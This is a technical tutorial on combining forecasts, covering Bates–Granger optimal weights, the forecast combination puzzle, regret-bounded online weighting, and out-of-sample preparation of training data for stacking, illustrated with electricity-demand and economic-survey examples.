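# Learning to combine forecasts: stacking, ridge regression and arbitrated ensembles

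## What combining forecasts does, and why it can reduce error

Forecast combination means merging several forecasts of the same quantity into one. In 1906 the statistician Francis Galton visited a competition to guess the weight of an ox and found that the average of 787 guesses was remarkably close to its real weight, as Wang, Hyndman and colleagues recount in *Forecast combinations* (2022). The theory dates from 1969, when J. M. Bates and Clive Granger worked out how much weight each of two forecasts should get. Research on the subject has grown since then, and by 2021 nearly 14% of the forecasting papers in the Web of Science database dealt with combination.

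For example, a grid operator has to match electricity generation to consumption at every moment, so it needs to forecast today how much power a country will draw at each hour tomorrow. *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models* (de Vilmarest, Dumas and Thorey, 2026) forecasts French national demand 24 hours ahead. It runs one statistical model, which adds up the effects of calendar and weather and adjusts its coefficients as new data arrive, on three sets of weather forecasts: Arpège from the French weather service, and HRES and EPS from ECMWF, the European weather centre. The temperatures in these sets typically differ by half a degree or more, so the model produces three different demand forecasts for the same hour.

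Each of the three is a base forecaster. A combiner is any procedure that turns their outputs into one number, usually by weighting each forecast and adding the results. Equal weights give the plain average. The horizon is how far ahead the forecast looks, here 24 hours. The ranking of base forecasters can change with the horizon. For example, the demand forecasts built on French weather data were by far the best at short horizons but had lost that lead at 24 hours.

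de Vilmarest and colleagues scored these single-number forecasts by root mean squared error (RMSE). To compute it, square each error, average the squares over the T forecasts, and take the square root:

RMSE = √( (1/T) × sum of (actual − forecast)² )

The result is in the units of the data, and squaring makes one large miss count for more than several small ones.

| Forecast of French demand, 24 hours ahead | RMSE 2023 (MW) | RMSE 2024 (MW) |
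|---|---|---|
| Arpège weather | 1117 | 1004 |
| HRES weather | 1112 | 1000 |
| EPS weather | 1251 | 1072 |
| Equal weights | 1097 | 957 |
| Constant weights, optimised on 2021–2022 | 1085 | 961 |
| Weights updated as errors come in | 1090 | 958 |
| Stacking, weights vary with temperature | 1082 | 960 |

Every combination had a lower error than every base forecaster in both years. The choice of combination method mattered much less. In 2024 the four methods were within 4 MW of each other, and the plain average had the lowest error. These errors are out-of-sample, meaning they were measured on periods not used for fitting. For example, the constant weights were fitted on data from 2021–2022 and tested on 2023 and 2024. Errors on the fitting data would be misleadingly low for any method flexible enough to fit the peculiarities of those years.

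An RMSE of 1000 MW means something only next to the size of French demand. Studies that compare methods across many series therefore often use the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides a forecaster's average absolute error by that of a simple seasonal repeat of past values:

MASE = average of |actual − forecast| ÷ average of |actual − actual one season earlier|

The numerator averages absolute errors over the forecast period, and the denominator, in the usual definition, averages them over the training history. For hourly demand with a daily cycle, "one season earlier" is the same hour on the previous day. A MASE of 0.6 means the forecaster's average absolute error was 60% as large as that from repeating the previous day's values.

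### How errors cancel

Averaging two forecasts can reduce error because their errors partly cancel when one is too high and the other too low. In Bates and Granger's example, two models forecast airline passenger miles for each month of 1953. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (Liu and Vasnev, 2026) reprints the errors. In July one model forecast 24 units too high and the other 10 too low, so their average was only 7 too high. In March both were too low, by 18 and 24, and the average was too low by 21. Over the year the two models had mean squared errors of 196 and 188, while the plain average of their forecasts had a mean squared error of 150.

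*When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) gives, in matrix form, an exact identity that explains this. For weights that sum to one, the squared error of the combination equals the weighted average of the individual squared errors minus the weighted average of the squared gaps between each forecast and the combination. This gives 338 − 289 = 49 for July, 450 − 9 = 441 for March, and 192 − 42 = 150 for the whole year.

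The identity requires no assumptions about probability or how the forecasts were produced. If no weight is negative, the second term cannot increase the error, so the error of a weighted average is never greater than the weighted average of its members' errors. The combination may still do worse than the best member, which is usually the comparison that matters.

Disagreement between the forecasts is therefore useful, provided it does not reduce their accuracy too much. Wang and colleagues give the main reasons why base forecasters disagree usefully: they use partly different information, or they adapt at different speeds when the process behind the data changes abruptly. They also warn that forecasts seldom fall neatly on opposite sides of the true value, since most use overlapping data and similar methods.

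### The best weight for two forecasts

Call the two forecasts f₁ and f₂ and their errors e₁ and e₂. Suppose that both are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero. The errors have variances s₁² and s₂² and correlation r. The combined forecast is

w f₁ + (1 − w) f₂

and because the weights sum to one, its error is w e₁ + (1 − w) e₂. That also averages zero, whatever w is. Granger (2001) later gave this as the reason for making the weights add to one. The variance of the combined error is

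V = w² s₁² + (1 − w)² s₂² + 2w(1 − w) r s₁s₂

For an unbiased forecast this variance is the mean squared error, so the w with the smallest V also has the smallest RMSE. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

w s₁² − (1 − w) s₂² + (1 − 2w) r s₁s₂ = 0

and solving for w gives Bates and Granger's formula:

best w = (s₂² − r s₁s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2r s₁s₂)

The denominator is the variance of e₁ − e₂, in other words of the gap between the two forecasts. It is positive unless the forecasts always differ by the same amount, which confirms that the solution is a minimum. At that minimum,

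V = s₁² s₂² (1 − r²) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2r s₁s₂)

This minimum variance can never exceed the variance of the better forecaster, because one choice of w puts all the weight on that forecaster. When the two are equally accurate, the expression simplifies to s²(1 + r)/2, as Clements shows in *Sir Clive W.J. Granger's Contributions to Forecasting* (2017). Combining them then halves the variance if their errors are uncorrelated, but reduces it by only 10% if the correlation is 0.8.

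Now take two unequal forecasters with error standard deviations of 2 and 3. The better one alone has variance 4.

| Correlation r | Best weight on the better forecaster | Variance at the best weight | Variance at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 2.77 | 3.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 3.26 | 3.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 3.86 | 4.75 |
| 0.67 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 5.25 |
| 0.8 | 1.24 | 3.81 | 5.65 |

At r = 0.2 the best weight reduces the variance from 4 to 3.26, and equal weights reduce it to 3.85. Once r passes 0.25, the plain average is worse than the better model alone. When the forecasters are similarly accurate, optimising the weights can gain almost nothing. The 1953 airline errors have a correlation a little over one half, and the formula gives a weight of 0.47 on the first model. The mean squared error at that weight is 149.9, against 150.0 for the plain average.

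### Correlated errors and negative weights

In the last row of the table, where r = 0.8, the better forecaster gets a weight of 1.24 and the weaker one −0.24, and the combination beats both. The weight on the weaker forecaster is (s₁² − r s₁s₂) divided by the same positive denominator, so it is negative when r exceeds s₁/s₂ (0.67 here).

When the better forecast is 1 GW too high, the weaker one is on average r s₂/s₁ GW too high. At r = 0.2 that is 0.3 GW, so the weaker forecast tends to lie on the same side of the better one as the truth, and moving some way towards it helps. At r = 0.8 it is 1.2 GW, so the weaker forecast tends to miss in the same direction by more, and the truth probably lies on the far side of the better forecast. If the better model gives 60 GW and the weaker one 61, the combination is 60 − 0.24 × 1, or about 59.8 GW. At r = 0.67, the weaker forecast doesn't indicate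 which way to adjust the better one, which is why the gain disappears there and returns at higher r. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, similarly explain that a negative weight lets the combination leave the range between the two forecasts, which is useful when both miss on the same side.

Real data can produce such weights too. Clements uses another of Bates and Granger's examples, an index of British gas, electricity and water output from 1950 to 1965, with one forecast from a straight-line trend and one from an exponential trend. The exponential forecasts had a sum of squared errors of 84.4, and giving the straight line a weight of 0.16 lowered it to 78.8. Much of that gain came from offsetting biases, since one model's forecasts tended to be too low and the other's too high. After a running correction for each model's average past error, the exponential forecasts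 alone had a sum of 77.0, and no weight between 0 and 1 on the straight line improved on that. The best weight was −0.22, which lowered the sum to 72.6. All of these weights were chosen in hindsight, so a forecaster at the time could not have used them.

Negative weights are also sensitive to estimation errors. Suppose the true correlation in the worked example is 0.8 and someone estimates it at 0.9. The formula then gives a weight of 1.64 instead of 1.24, and the variance of the combination rises to 4.36, which is worse than the better model alone. Estimating a true correlation of 0.2 as 0.3 moves the weight only from 0.74 to 0.77. When two forecasts nearly coincide, the denominator of the formula is close to zero, so small errors in its inputs change the weight a lot. Most practitioners respond by trimming, which sets negative weights to zero. Radchenko and colleagues found that trimming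 helps because it makes the estimated weights more stable, but that zero is rarely the best cut-off. On the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, a tuned cut-off in some cases beat equal weights by more than 10% for inflation and more than 20% for unemployment.

The errors of base forecasters are usually highly correlated. The RMSEs for French demand imply that the errors of the three base forecasters had an average correlation of about 0.84 in 2023 and 0.81 in 2024. This is unsurprising, since the three are one model run on different weather forecasts, and it explains why a plain average of them removed only about 13% of their typical squared error in 2024.

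### More than two forecasters

For M base forecasters the ingredients form a table with M rows and M columns, the error covariance matrix C. Its diagonal holds each forecaster's error variance, and the other entries hold the covariances between pairs. Wang and colleagues give the minimum-variance weights as

w = C⁻¹**1** / (**1**′C⁻¹**1**)

where **1** is a column of M ones and the denominator makes the weights sum to one. With M = 2 this is Bates and Granger's formula again.

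The matrix accounts for redundancy as well as accuracy. For example, suppose forecasters A, B and C each have error variance 4, the errors of A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and C's errors are uncorrelated with both. The formula gives A and B weights of about 0.26 each and C a weight of 0.49, so A and B together get roughly the weight of one forecaster. The combined variance is 1.95, against 2.13 for equal weights.

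Four of the load forecasts at ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, come from the same model with different weather inputs (Woodfin and Billo, *Board Education*, 2024). Another forecast averages those four with two from a different system. A plain average of the six gives that one model two thirds of the weight. On certain days, two of the four versions also use the most extreme weather forecast for each zone, so they probably violate the assumption of unbiased errors.

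Whether minimum-variance weights would do better in Texas depends on how well C can be estimated, since the true matrix is unknown. Six forecasters require estimates of 21 separate variances and covariances, and fifty require 1,275, all from a finite record of past errors whose pattern may itself be shifting. ERCOT's *Load* page provides the data for such a record, listing the hourly forecasts of all its models alongside actual demand. But Wang and colleagues note that the sample estimate of C can be quite unstable when errors are highly correlated, and estimating it can easily add more error than the optimal weights would remove.

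Practical combiners therefore differ mainly in how they get their weights. *Telescope* (Bauer, Leznik and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier ensembles that set weights from past error, learn them, or use a second model to find them. A fixed rule sets the weights by formula, for example by making them equal or inversely proportional to past squared error. Stacking fits a model that predicts the outcome from the base forecasters' out-of-sample forecasts, and ridge regression is a version of stacking that keeps the weights stable. Arbitration trains a separate model, an arbiter, to predict the size of each base forecaster's next error, and gives more weight to forecasters with smaller predicted errors.

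## Combining by fixed rules, and why equal weights are hard to beat

The simplest fixed rule is the mean, which gives each of M base forecasts a weight of 1/M. It needs no history because there are no weights to estimate. Most published consensus forecasts are calculated this way. According to *Optimizing Forecast Combination Weights Using Exponentially Weighted Hit and Win Rate Losses* (2025), the consensus for a company's earnings is typically the average of all available analyst estimates.

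One extreme forecast can move the mean a long way. Suppose five models forecast demand of 57, 60, 61, 63 and 79 GW. The mean is 64 GW, higher than four of the five. The median, the middle value when the forecasts are in order, is 61 GW. A trimmed mean drops the k highest and k lowest forecasts and averages the rest, which gives 61.3 GW for k = 1. Both are less sensitive to extreme forecasts than the mean, but they can be less accurate when there are none. With many forecasts whose errors are independent and normally distributed, the median's error variance is about 57% larger than the mean's.

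None of these three rules uses past accuracy, so a model that has forecast badly for a year counts as much as one that has forecast well.

### Weights from past errors

Inverse-error weighting does use the record. If φᵢ is forecaster i's average past error, usually the mean squared error, then

wᵢ = (1/φᵢ) / (1/φ₁ + … + 1/φ_M)

*The forecast combination puzzle* (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, 2016) shows why equal weights are hard to beat. When the base forecasters' errors are uncorrelated, the minimum-variance weights are inversely proportional to each forecaster's error variance.

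For the earlier two forecasters, with error standard deviations of 2 and 3, weighting by inverse squared error gives the better one a weight of 0.69, whatever the correlation. At a correlation of 0.2, the combined variance is 3.28, and the best possible is 3.26. At 0.8 it is 4.81, which is worse than using the better forecaster alone (4.00) or the best weights (3.81). Claeskens and colleagues derive a general bound for two forecasters, under which the variance from inverse-error weights is at most 1/(1 − r²) times the minimum. The excess over the minimum is therefore at most 4% at r = 0.2 and 178% at r = 0.8.

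The main omission in all these rules is correlation. In the earlier example, where A and B are near-copies and C is independent, inverse-error weighting gives each forecaster a third of the weight, as the mean does. The minimum-variance formula gave C about half.

In practice, inverse-error weights are often close to equal. In *Ensemble Forecasting of Power Quality Parameters*, Domagk, Feistel and colleagues (2026) forecast 716 weekly series from the German and Estonian transmission grids a year ahead. They built every combination of two or more of eight models, and combined each set using the mean, the median, inverse-error weights and inverse-rank weights. The median of four models did best, with an average percentage error of 17.68%. The same four models gave 17.74% with rank weights and 17.77% with inverse-error weights, against 18.22% for the best single model. The four had errors between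 18.2% and 20.9%, so the inverse-error formula gives them weights between 0.23 and 0.26. The choice of models mattered more than the combining rule. The weighted rules didn't beat the median even though Domagk and colleagues computed the weights from errors in the test year itself, which gave those rules an unfair advantage.

A recent-window rule uses the same formula but computes φᵢ from only the last few errors, so that the weights follow changes in skill. Much of the movement in short-window weights is chance, however. If errors are independent and normal, the average of the last 8 squared errors has a standard deviation equal to 50% of the true mean squared error, and with 100 errors it is still 14%.

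### Online rules and regret

Online rules update the weights after every outcome, and some of them have a guarantee that holds for any sequence of data. The guarantee is about regret. Let ℓᵢ,ₜ be forecaster i's loss in period t, for example its squared error, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let Lᵢ,ₜ be its total loss up to and including period t. Then

regret after T periods = (sum over t of Σᵢ wᵢ,ₜ ℓᵢ,ₜ) − (smallest Lᵢ,T)

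The first term is the weighted average of the base forecasters' losses, summed over time. The second is the total loss of the forecaster that was best in hindsight. The combination's total squared error can't exceed the first term, so an upper limit on regret also limits how much that error can exceed the best single forecaster's.

The crudest online rule, follow-the-leader, puts all the weight on the forecaster with the lowest total loss so far. Its regret is at most the number of times the leader changes multiplied by the largest gap between the forecasters' losses in any one period, a bound quoted in *From Many Models, One* (Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Li, 2025). This guarantee is good when one model is clearly best but poor when two models keep swapping the lead.

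Exponential weighting, also called Hedge, is a smoother version:

wᵢ,ₜ = exp(−η Lᵢ,ₜ₋₁) / Σⱼ exp(−η Lⱼ,ₜ₋₁)

The learning rate η sets how strongly past losses count. At η = 0 the weights stay equal, and as η grows the rule approaches follow-the-leader. For any losses between 0 and 1,

regret ≤ (ln M)/η + ηT/8

and with η = √(8 ln M / T) this becomes

regret ≤ √(T ln M / 2)

To prove the first bound, let W be the sum of exp(−ηLᵢ) over all forecasters, which starts at M. At the end, W is at least as large as the best forecaster's term, so ln W has fallen by at most ln M + η × (best total loss). By Hoeffding's lemma, ln W falls in each period by at least η × (weighted average loss) − η²/8. Summing these falls over all periods, comparing the sum with the upper limit and dividing by η gives the bound.

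With ten forecasters and 1,000 periods, the bound is 34, or 0.034 per forecast on the 0-to-1 scale. With 100 periods it is 0.107 per forecast, which is often larger than the differences between the forecasters. The bound also assumes that each loss is known before the next forecast is due. For longer horizons, Ballarin and colleagues say the guarantee needs a separate analysis.

The bound guarantees only that the combiner will perform close to the best *single* forecaster, which is a modest target for forecast combination. In the 1953 airline example, a combiner with zero regret could have scored 188, like the better model, when the plain average scored 150. Exponential weighting also tends towards this outcome, because a forecaster that stays slightly better builds up a growing lead and eventually gets nearly all the weight, however useful the others are for cancelling errors. Some variants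 replace each forecaster's loss with the slope of the combined loss with respect to its weight. The combiner is then compared with the best fixed set of non-negative weights, and correlation between errors affects the result.

Ballarin and colleagues prove tighter bounds for when one forecaster has a lower expected loss than all the others by a fixed gap. Regret then stops growing with T, but the constants are large. With ten forecasters, a gap of 0.1 and independent periods, their bound for a version with a declining learning rate is about 365, and the ordinary bound is lower for roughly the first 100,000 periods. When they forecast quarterly US GDP growth with ensembles of randomly generated neural networks, follow-the-leader and AdaHedge, which tunes its own learning rate, had substantially lower squared errors than averaging or recent-window weights. In their simulations, the online rules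 generally had a much larger advantage when the pool contained the ideal predictor.

### When the best forecaster changes

With exponential weighting, old losses affect the weights for a long time. Suppose forecaster A's loss is 0.25 lower than B's every day for 100 days, and η is 0.2. B's weight falls to 0.7%. If B's loss is then 0.25 lower than A's every day, B needs another 100 days to get back to a weight of one half.

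Fixed share adds one step. After each exponential update, which gives weights vᵢ, it redistributes a small fraction α equally:

wᵢ = (1 − α) vᵢ + α/M

No weight can now fall below α/M, so a forecaster with a low weight can regain it quickly. With α = 0.01 in the example, B's weight falls only to about 10%, and after the swap it returns to one half in about 35 days. The drawback is that the worse forecaster keeps about 10% of the weight for as long as nothing changes.

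The guarantee now covers a harder comparison, namely the best *sequence* of forecasters with k switches:

regret ≤ [(k + 1) ln M + k ln(1/α) + (T − k − 1) ln(1/(1 − α))]/η + ηT/8

With ten forecasters, 1,000 periods and three switches, the best choices of α and η give a bound of about 122, compared with 34 for no switches. Choosing α still amounts to guessing how often the ranking changes.

### The forecast combination puzzle

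In *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*, Stock and Watson (2004) forecast output growth using data from 1959 to 1999 and up to 73 predictors per country. Forecasts from single predictors were unstable and on average did worse than a model that used only past growth. Combinations often did better than that model, and the most successful ones, like the mean, were the least sensitive to how the individual forecasts had recently performed. Stock and Watson called the repeated success of simple combinations over sophisticated adaptive ones the forecast combination puzzle. It is a puzzle because, given all these rules and the formula for the best weights, the plain average should be easy to beat.

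The success of equal weights is a puzzle because the optimal formula can also produce them, so the truly best weights can never do worse than the mean. Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attributed this success to error in estimating the optimal weights from a limited history. Their simulations and their reanalysis of an earlier study by Stock and Watson supported this explanation. They also endorsed the common advice to ignore error covariances when estimating weights, which in effect means inverse-error weighting.

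Claeskens and colleagues worked out the theory. The usual derivation treats the weight as a fixed number, but in practice it is an estimate and varies from sample to sample. For two forecasts and a weight w estimated independently of them, the variance of the combination is its variance at the average weight, plus

var(w) × var(f₁ − f₂)

Equal weights avoid the error that comes from estimating weights, so they can be more accurate than estimated weights even when they are not optimal. An estimated weight that is correlated with the forecasts can also bias the combination, even when both forecasts are unbiased.

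### How much history the weights need

Regression theory gives the size of the penalty. Let V be the minimum variance and D the variance of the gap between two forecasts. A combination whose weight is off by δ has variance V + δ²D. Estimating the weight by regression on n independent past errors gives δ a variance of about V/(nD). Multiplying by D, the D cancels and the expected penalty is V/n. So it costs the same whether the forecasts are nearly identical or very different. With M forecasters and weights that sum to one, there are M − 1 weights to estimate, and the penalty is about

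V × (M − 1)/n

Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, compare this with the best weights' gain over the mean. If the mean's variance exceeds V by a fraction g, fitted weights match the mean when n is about (M − 1)/g.

Consider two forecasters with error variances of 4 and 4.4 and a correlation of 0.8. The best weights, 0.62 and 0.38, give a variance of 3.754. Equal weights give 3.778. The gain is 0.024, so the break-even point is 3.754/0.024, or about 158 past errors. With the variances of 4 and 9 and the correlation of 0.2 used earlier, the gain is 3.85 − 3.26 = 0.59, and about six errors are enough. (The approximation is rough for records this short. For normal errors the exact penalty is V/(n − 2), which makes it eight.)

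| Forecasters | n to break even if the best weights gain 1% | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| 6 | 500 | 100 | 25 |
| 50 | 4,900 | 980 | 245 |

These counts are for independent errors, but forecast errors often persist from one period to the next. If the combined error and the gap between two forecasts both have a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.5 that decays geometrically, the penalty rises by two thirds and the count of 158 rises to about 264.

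The formula agrees well with simulation. Claeskens and colleagues ran a million trials in which they estimated one weight from 28 past errors. When the two forecasters were about equally accurate, estimated optimal weights had a variance 3–4% higher than equal weights, close to the predicted 1/28 (3.6%). Inverse-error weights raised the variance hardly at all. When the forecasters' accuracy differed most, the ranking reversed, with variances of 2.71 for equal weights, 2.32 for inverse-error weights and 2.28 for estimated optimal weights.

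### When learning should pay

So learning weights requires forecasters that differ in accuracy or redundancy, and enough history per weight. Economic forecasters mostly lack those differences. Elliott and Liao found that pairs of forecasters in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters had similar error variances and strongly positive error correlations when predicting real GDP between 1968 and 2019. For 6,648 groups of three who had forecast more than 40 quarters in common, the mean beat fitted weights out of sample about half the time. Elliott and Liao also drew random correlation matrices with equal variances, positive correlations and no negative optimal weights. With seven forecasters and 100 past errors, nearly all the possible gains were smaller than the estimation penalty, and with 200 errors about 90% still were.

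Equal weights also worked well for electricity prices when no forecaster dominated, according to a 2014 comparison by Nowotarski and colleagues cited in *Driver Identification and PCA-Augmented Selection—Shrinkage Framework for Nordic System Price Forecasting* (Adeli Sadabad, Hesamzadeh and colleagues, 2025). In that comparison, constrained regression weights were a good compromise between robustness and accuracy, but unconstrained regression was unsuitable.

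Having few forecasters helps learned weights beat equal weights, because each extra forecaster adds a weight to estimate. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) tests methods for combining a seasonal and a subseasonal forecast of the date of the first hard freeze, so there is only one weight to learn. Equal weights did worse than most other methods, both in simulations and on the real data, which makes this a counterexample to the puzzle.

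When each history is short, pooling similar series can provide more errors for estimating the weights. Two years of monthly forecasts for 100 products give 2,400 errors, which are useful provided that the same weights suit all the products and their errors don't all move together.

More data doesn't help if the forecasters' relative skill changes. Suppose the weights are estimated perfectly, but then the forecasters with variances 4 and 9 swap skill levels. The combination now has 74% of its weight on the worse forecaster, and its variance is 5.6, compared with 3.85 for equal weights. In Stock and Watson's data the individual forecasts were unstable, so it isn't surprising that rules that made little use of recent performance did well.

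### Recent attempts to improve on the mean

Elliott and Liao propose a compromise, which is to use the subset of forecasters whose plain average had the lowest past error. They chose this method because they proved that, under the restrictions above, the case least favourable to the mean is one where the best policy is to drop some forecasters and average the rest equally. They tested it with 100 past errors per trial. The table gives mean squared errors, each including 1.0 of unforecastable error.

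| Simulated pool | Best weights, if known | Fitted weights | Equal weights | Chosen subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 forecasters, 6 of them near-copies | 1.500 | 1.614 | 1.735 | 1.530 |
| 8 forecasters, 1 redundant | 1.143 | 1.230 | 1.156 | 1.214 |
| 8 forecasters, random positive correlations | 1.385 | 1.490 | 1.407 | 1.448 |
| 7 forecasters, same, but best weights may be negative | 1.313 | 1.398 | 1.469 | 1.465 |

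The subset rule works very well when the pool is full of near-identical forecasts, but it does worse than the mean in the two middle rows. Ordinary fitted weights do best in the last row, so the case for equal weights depends partly on ruling out negative weights.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Improving the Simple Average Combined Forecast via Factor-Adjusted Regularization*, a University of California, Riverside working paper, start from the mean f̄ and estimate only the departures from it. They write each forecast as f̄ plus a deviation dᵢ, and the combination as

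f̄ + Σᵢ βᵢ dᵢ

The βᵢ come from regressing the mean's past errors on the deviations, with a penalty that keeps the coefficients small or sets many of them to zero. If every βᵢ is zero, the result is the plain average. The deviations always add to zero, so forecaster i's weight is 1/M + βᵢ minus the average β, and the weights sum to one automatically. An earlier method by Diebold and Shin regresses the same errors on the forecasts themselves, which are much more strongly correlated with one another than the deviations are.

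Lee and Lee tested this on five monthly US series, with 119 forecasts per series, each from a regression on one predictor. They estimated the weights on 480 months and tested them on the 120 months to December 2019. The table shows squared error relative to that of the mean, so a value below one indicates a smaller error than the mean's. Boosting builds up the coefficients in many tiny steps, and ridge regression penalises their squared size.

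| Series | Boosting, 1 month ahead | Boosting, 2 months | Boosting, 3 months | Ridge, 1 month | Ordinary regression, 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal income | 0.961 | 1.014 | 1.000 | 1.007 | 1.631 |
| Consumer prices | 0.883 | 0.929 | 1.005 | 0.932 | 2.064 |
| Consumption prices | 0.866 | 0.932 | 1.014 | 0.913 | 1.516 |
| Industrial production | 0.985 | 1.086 | 0.961 | 1.016 | 1.539 |
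| Unemployment | 0.877 | 0.877 | 0.948 | 0.926 | 1.175 |

The last column, where 119 unpenalised weights are fitted to 480 errors, shows the puzzle most clearly. The penalised versions avoid results that bad, and at one month boosting cuts the squared error by 12–13% for both price indices and unemployment. These gains are statistically significant, but most disappear by three months. A lasso variant did worse than the mean in 9 of the 15 pairs of series and horizon. Adding common factors beyond the mean didn't help either.

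The setting also favours learned weights. The history is 40 years long, and Lee and Lee did not try to build strong individual forecasts, so their average of 119 one-predictor regressions includes many weak ones and is easier to beat than the mean of a few good models. Still, starting from the mean and penalising departures from it is a sensible response to the estimation penalty.

*The Simulacrum* (2026) tries to avoid estimating weights separately for each series. It trains a neural network on simulated series, each a randomly weighted sum of series from two standard kinds of time series model, exponential smoothing and ARIMA. Because the true weights are known in the simulation, the network can learn to predict the weights and the forecast directly from a series. How well this works on real data depends on how closely real series resemble these mixtures.

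Liu and Vasnev leave the weights equal and correct the average forecast instead. In the 1953 airline data, the errors of the average have an autocorrelation of about 0.54. Adding half of last month's error to the next forecast lowers the mean squared error from 150 to 103, a bigger improvement than combining itself gave. On the Survey of Professional Forecasters, leaving out the pandemic years 2020–2022, the same correction lowered the RMSE by about 15% for unemployment, real GDP and industrial production one quarter ahead. It did not improve the forecasts of consumer prices. With the pandemic years included, it made the unemployment forecasts 16% worse.

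The last error also isn't available when a forecaster predicts next quarter, because this quarter's outcome isn't known yet. When Liu and Vasnev used the survey's estimate of the current quarter in place of that outcome, the gain for unemployment shrank to 5% and the other three series gained almost nothing. With only published outcomes, the best correction improved the unemployment forecasts by 1%.

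## Preparing past forecasts to train a combiner

Liu and Vasnev's correction lost most of its gain when restricted to information available at the time of the forecast. The same restriction applies to every method that learns weights. A combiner needs a record of what each base forecaster predicted out-of-sample and what then happened.

The cleanest record of past forecasts is an archive of those issued in real time, like the one ERCOT publishes. Many organisations have no such archive, or have since replaced some of the models in it, so they simulate one by fitting their current models to earlier parts of the history and forecasting the period after each part.

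### Why fitted values mislead a combiner

Fitted values, the outputs a model gives for the periods it was trained on, are a poor substitute for past forecasts because they can make a model look more accurate than it is on new data. Suppose forecaster A is a simple regression and forecaster B copies the demand of the most similar day in its training data. On a training day, the most similar day is that day itself, so B's fitted value is exactly right. On a new day, B has to copy a different day. The table gives demand in GW.

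| Day | Actual | A, fitted | B, fitted | A, out-of-sample | B, out-of-sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 60 | 61 | 60 | 61 | 64 |
| Tuesday | 64 | 63 | 64 | 62 | 66 |
| Wednesday | 58 | 60 | 58 | 60 | 57 |
| Thursday | 62 | 60 | 62 | 60 | 59 |
| Mean squared error | | 2.5 | 0 | 3.25 | 7.5 |

If the weights must sum to one, training on the fitted values gives B a weight of 1, because that makes the error zero. Training on the out-of-sample forecasts gives B a weight of 0.26. With that weight, the combination has a mean squared error of 2.67 on these four days, against 3.19 for the plain average and 7.5 for B alone.

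Milder overfitting distorts the weights in the same direction. If a regression with p coefficients contains the true relationship and is fitted to n observations with noise variance σ², its expected squared error is σ²(1 − p/n) on the outcomes it was fitted to and σ²(1 + p/n) on new outcomes with the same inputs. With 100 observations, these errors are 0.95σ² and 1.05σ² for a regression with 5 coefficients, and 0.5σ² and 1.5σ² for one with 50. Inverse-error weighting therefore gives the larger model 66% of the weight if it uses errors on the fitted outcomes, and 41% if it uses errors on new outcomes.

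### Splitting the history

The simplest procedure, a single holdout, is to train the base forecasters on, say, the first 80% of the history, forecast the rest, and train the combiner on those forecasts. This needs only one fit per forecaster. But if the holdout is one horizon long, each series provides only one forecast for each step ahead. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) warns that errors from one such period may reflect conditions peculiar to it, such as Christmas sales.

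Rolling-origin cross-validation repeats the exercise at several dates. Bosch, Shchur and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting*, describe a version with K folds for a horizon of H steps. The first fold removes the last K windows of length H, trains every base forecaster on what remains, and forecasts the next window. Each later fold puts one window back into the training data, refits the forecasters and forecasts the window after it. With 1,000 hourly observations, a 48-hour horizon and five folds, this gives:

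| Fold | Training hours | Forecast hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–760 | 761–808 |
| 2 | 1–808 | 809–856 |
| 3 | 1–856 | 857–904 |
| 4 | 1–904 | 905–952 |
| 5 | 1–952 | 953–1,000 |

Each forecaster now has 240 out-of-sample forecasts, five for each step ahead. The training period in the table keeps growing, which suits short series. A rolling window of fixed length drops the oldest data instead, which may be better when old patterns no longer apply.

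The blocked growing-window scheme gets more forecasts from the same history. Cerqueira, Torgo and colleagues (2018), in *Arbitrage of forecasting experts*, cut the training data into ten consecutive blocks. They trained the forecasters on block 1 and tested them on block 2, then trained on blocks 1 and 2 and tested on block 3, and so on through block 10. With 1,000 observations, this gives 900 out-of-sample forecasts from nine fits. They used these forecasts to train their arbiters and a stacking combiner. For stacking, they tried several schemes, including a single holdout, and found this one best.

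The drawback is that the early forecasts come from models trained on little data. Cerqueira and colleagues trained on half of each series, and their shortest series had 949 values, so its first block had about 47. A model that needs a lot of data will perform worse in those early blocks than it does now, so the combiner will give it too little weight. Cerqueira and colleagues also forecast only one step ahead, with all earlier actual values available as inputs. For a longer horizon, each forecast in a block must use only the data available on the date that forecast is made.

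### Why shuffled folds leak the future

Ordinary cross-validation shuffles the observations, divides them into folds, and predicts each fold with a model trained on the others. The training data for a given day then usually includes later dates. Suppose a series changes each day by an independent random step with variance 1. No forecast of tomorrow's value can have an error variance below 1, but averaging the values from yesterday and tomorrow gives an estimate of today's value with an error variance of 0.5. Shuffled folds let a flexible model use neighbours on both sides in this way.

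Shuffled folds still give valid error estimates if the series is stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour doesn't change over time, and the model uses only past values of the series and captures all the dependence between them. Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, tested how far this holds in practice. They used eleven procedures to estimate a model's error from the first 70% of each of 62 real series, then compared the estimates with the model's actual error on the last 30%. Cross-validation tended to underestimate the error, and procedures that kept the time order tended to overestimate it. Shuffled folds had the best average rank on the 31 stationary series but one of the worst on the 31 non-stationary ones, where holdouts did best.

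That experiment was about the error of a single model. A combiner can tolerate error estimates that are too low by the same proportion for every forecaster, since the relative weights don't change. Leakage is unlikely to affect every forecaster equally, because a flexible model can exploit neighbouring values and a seasonal repeat can't.

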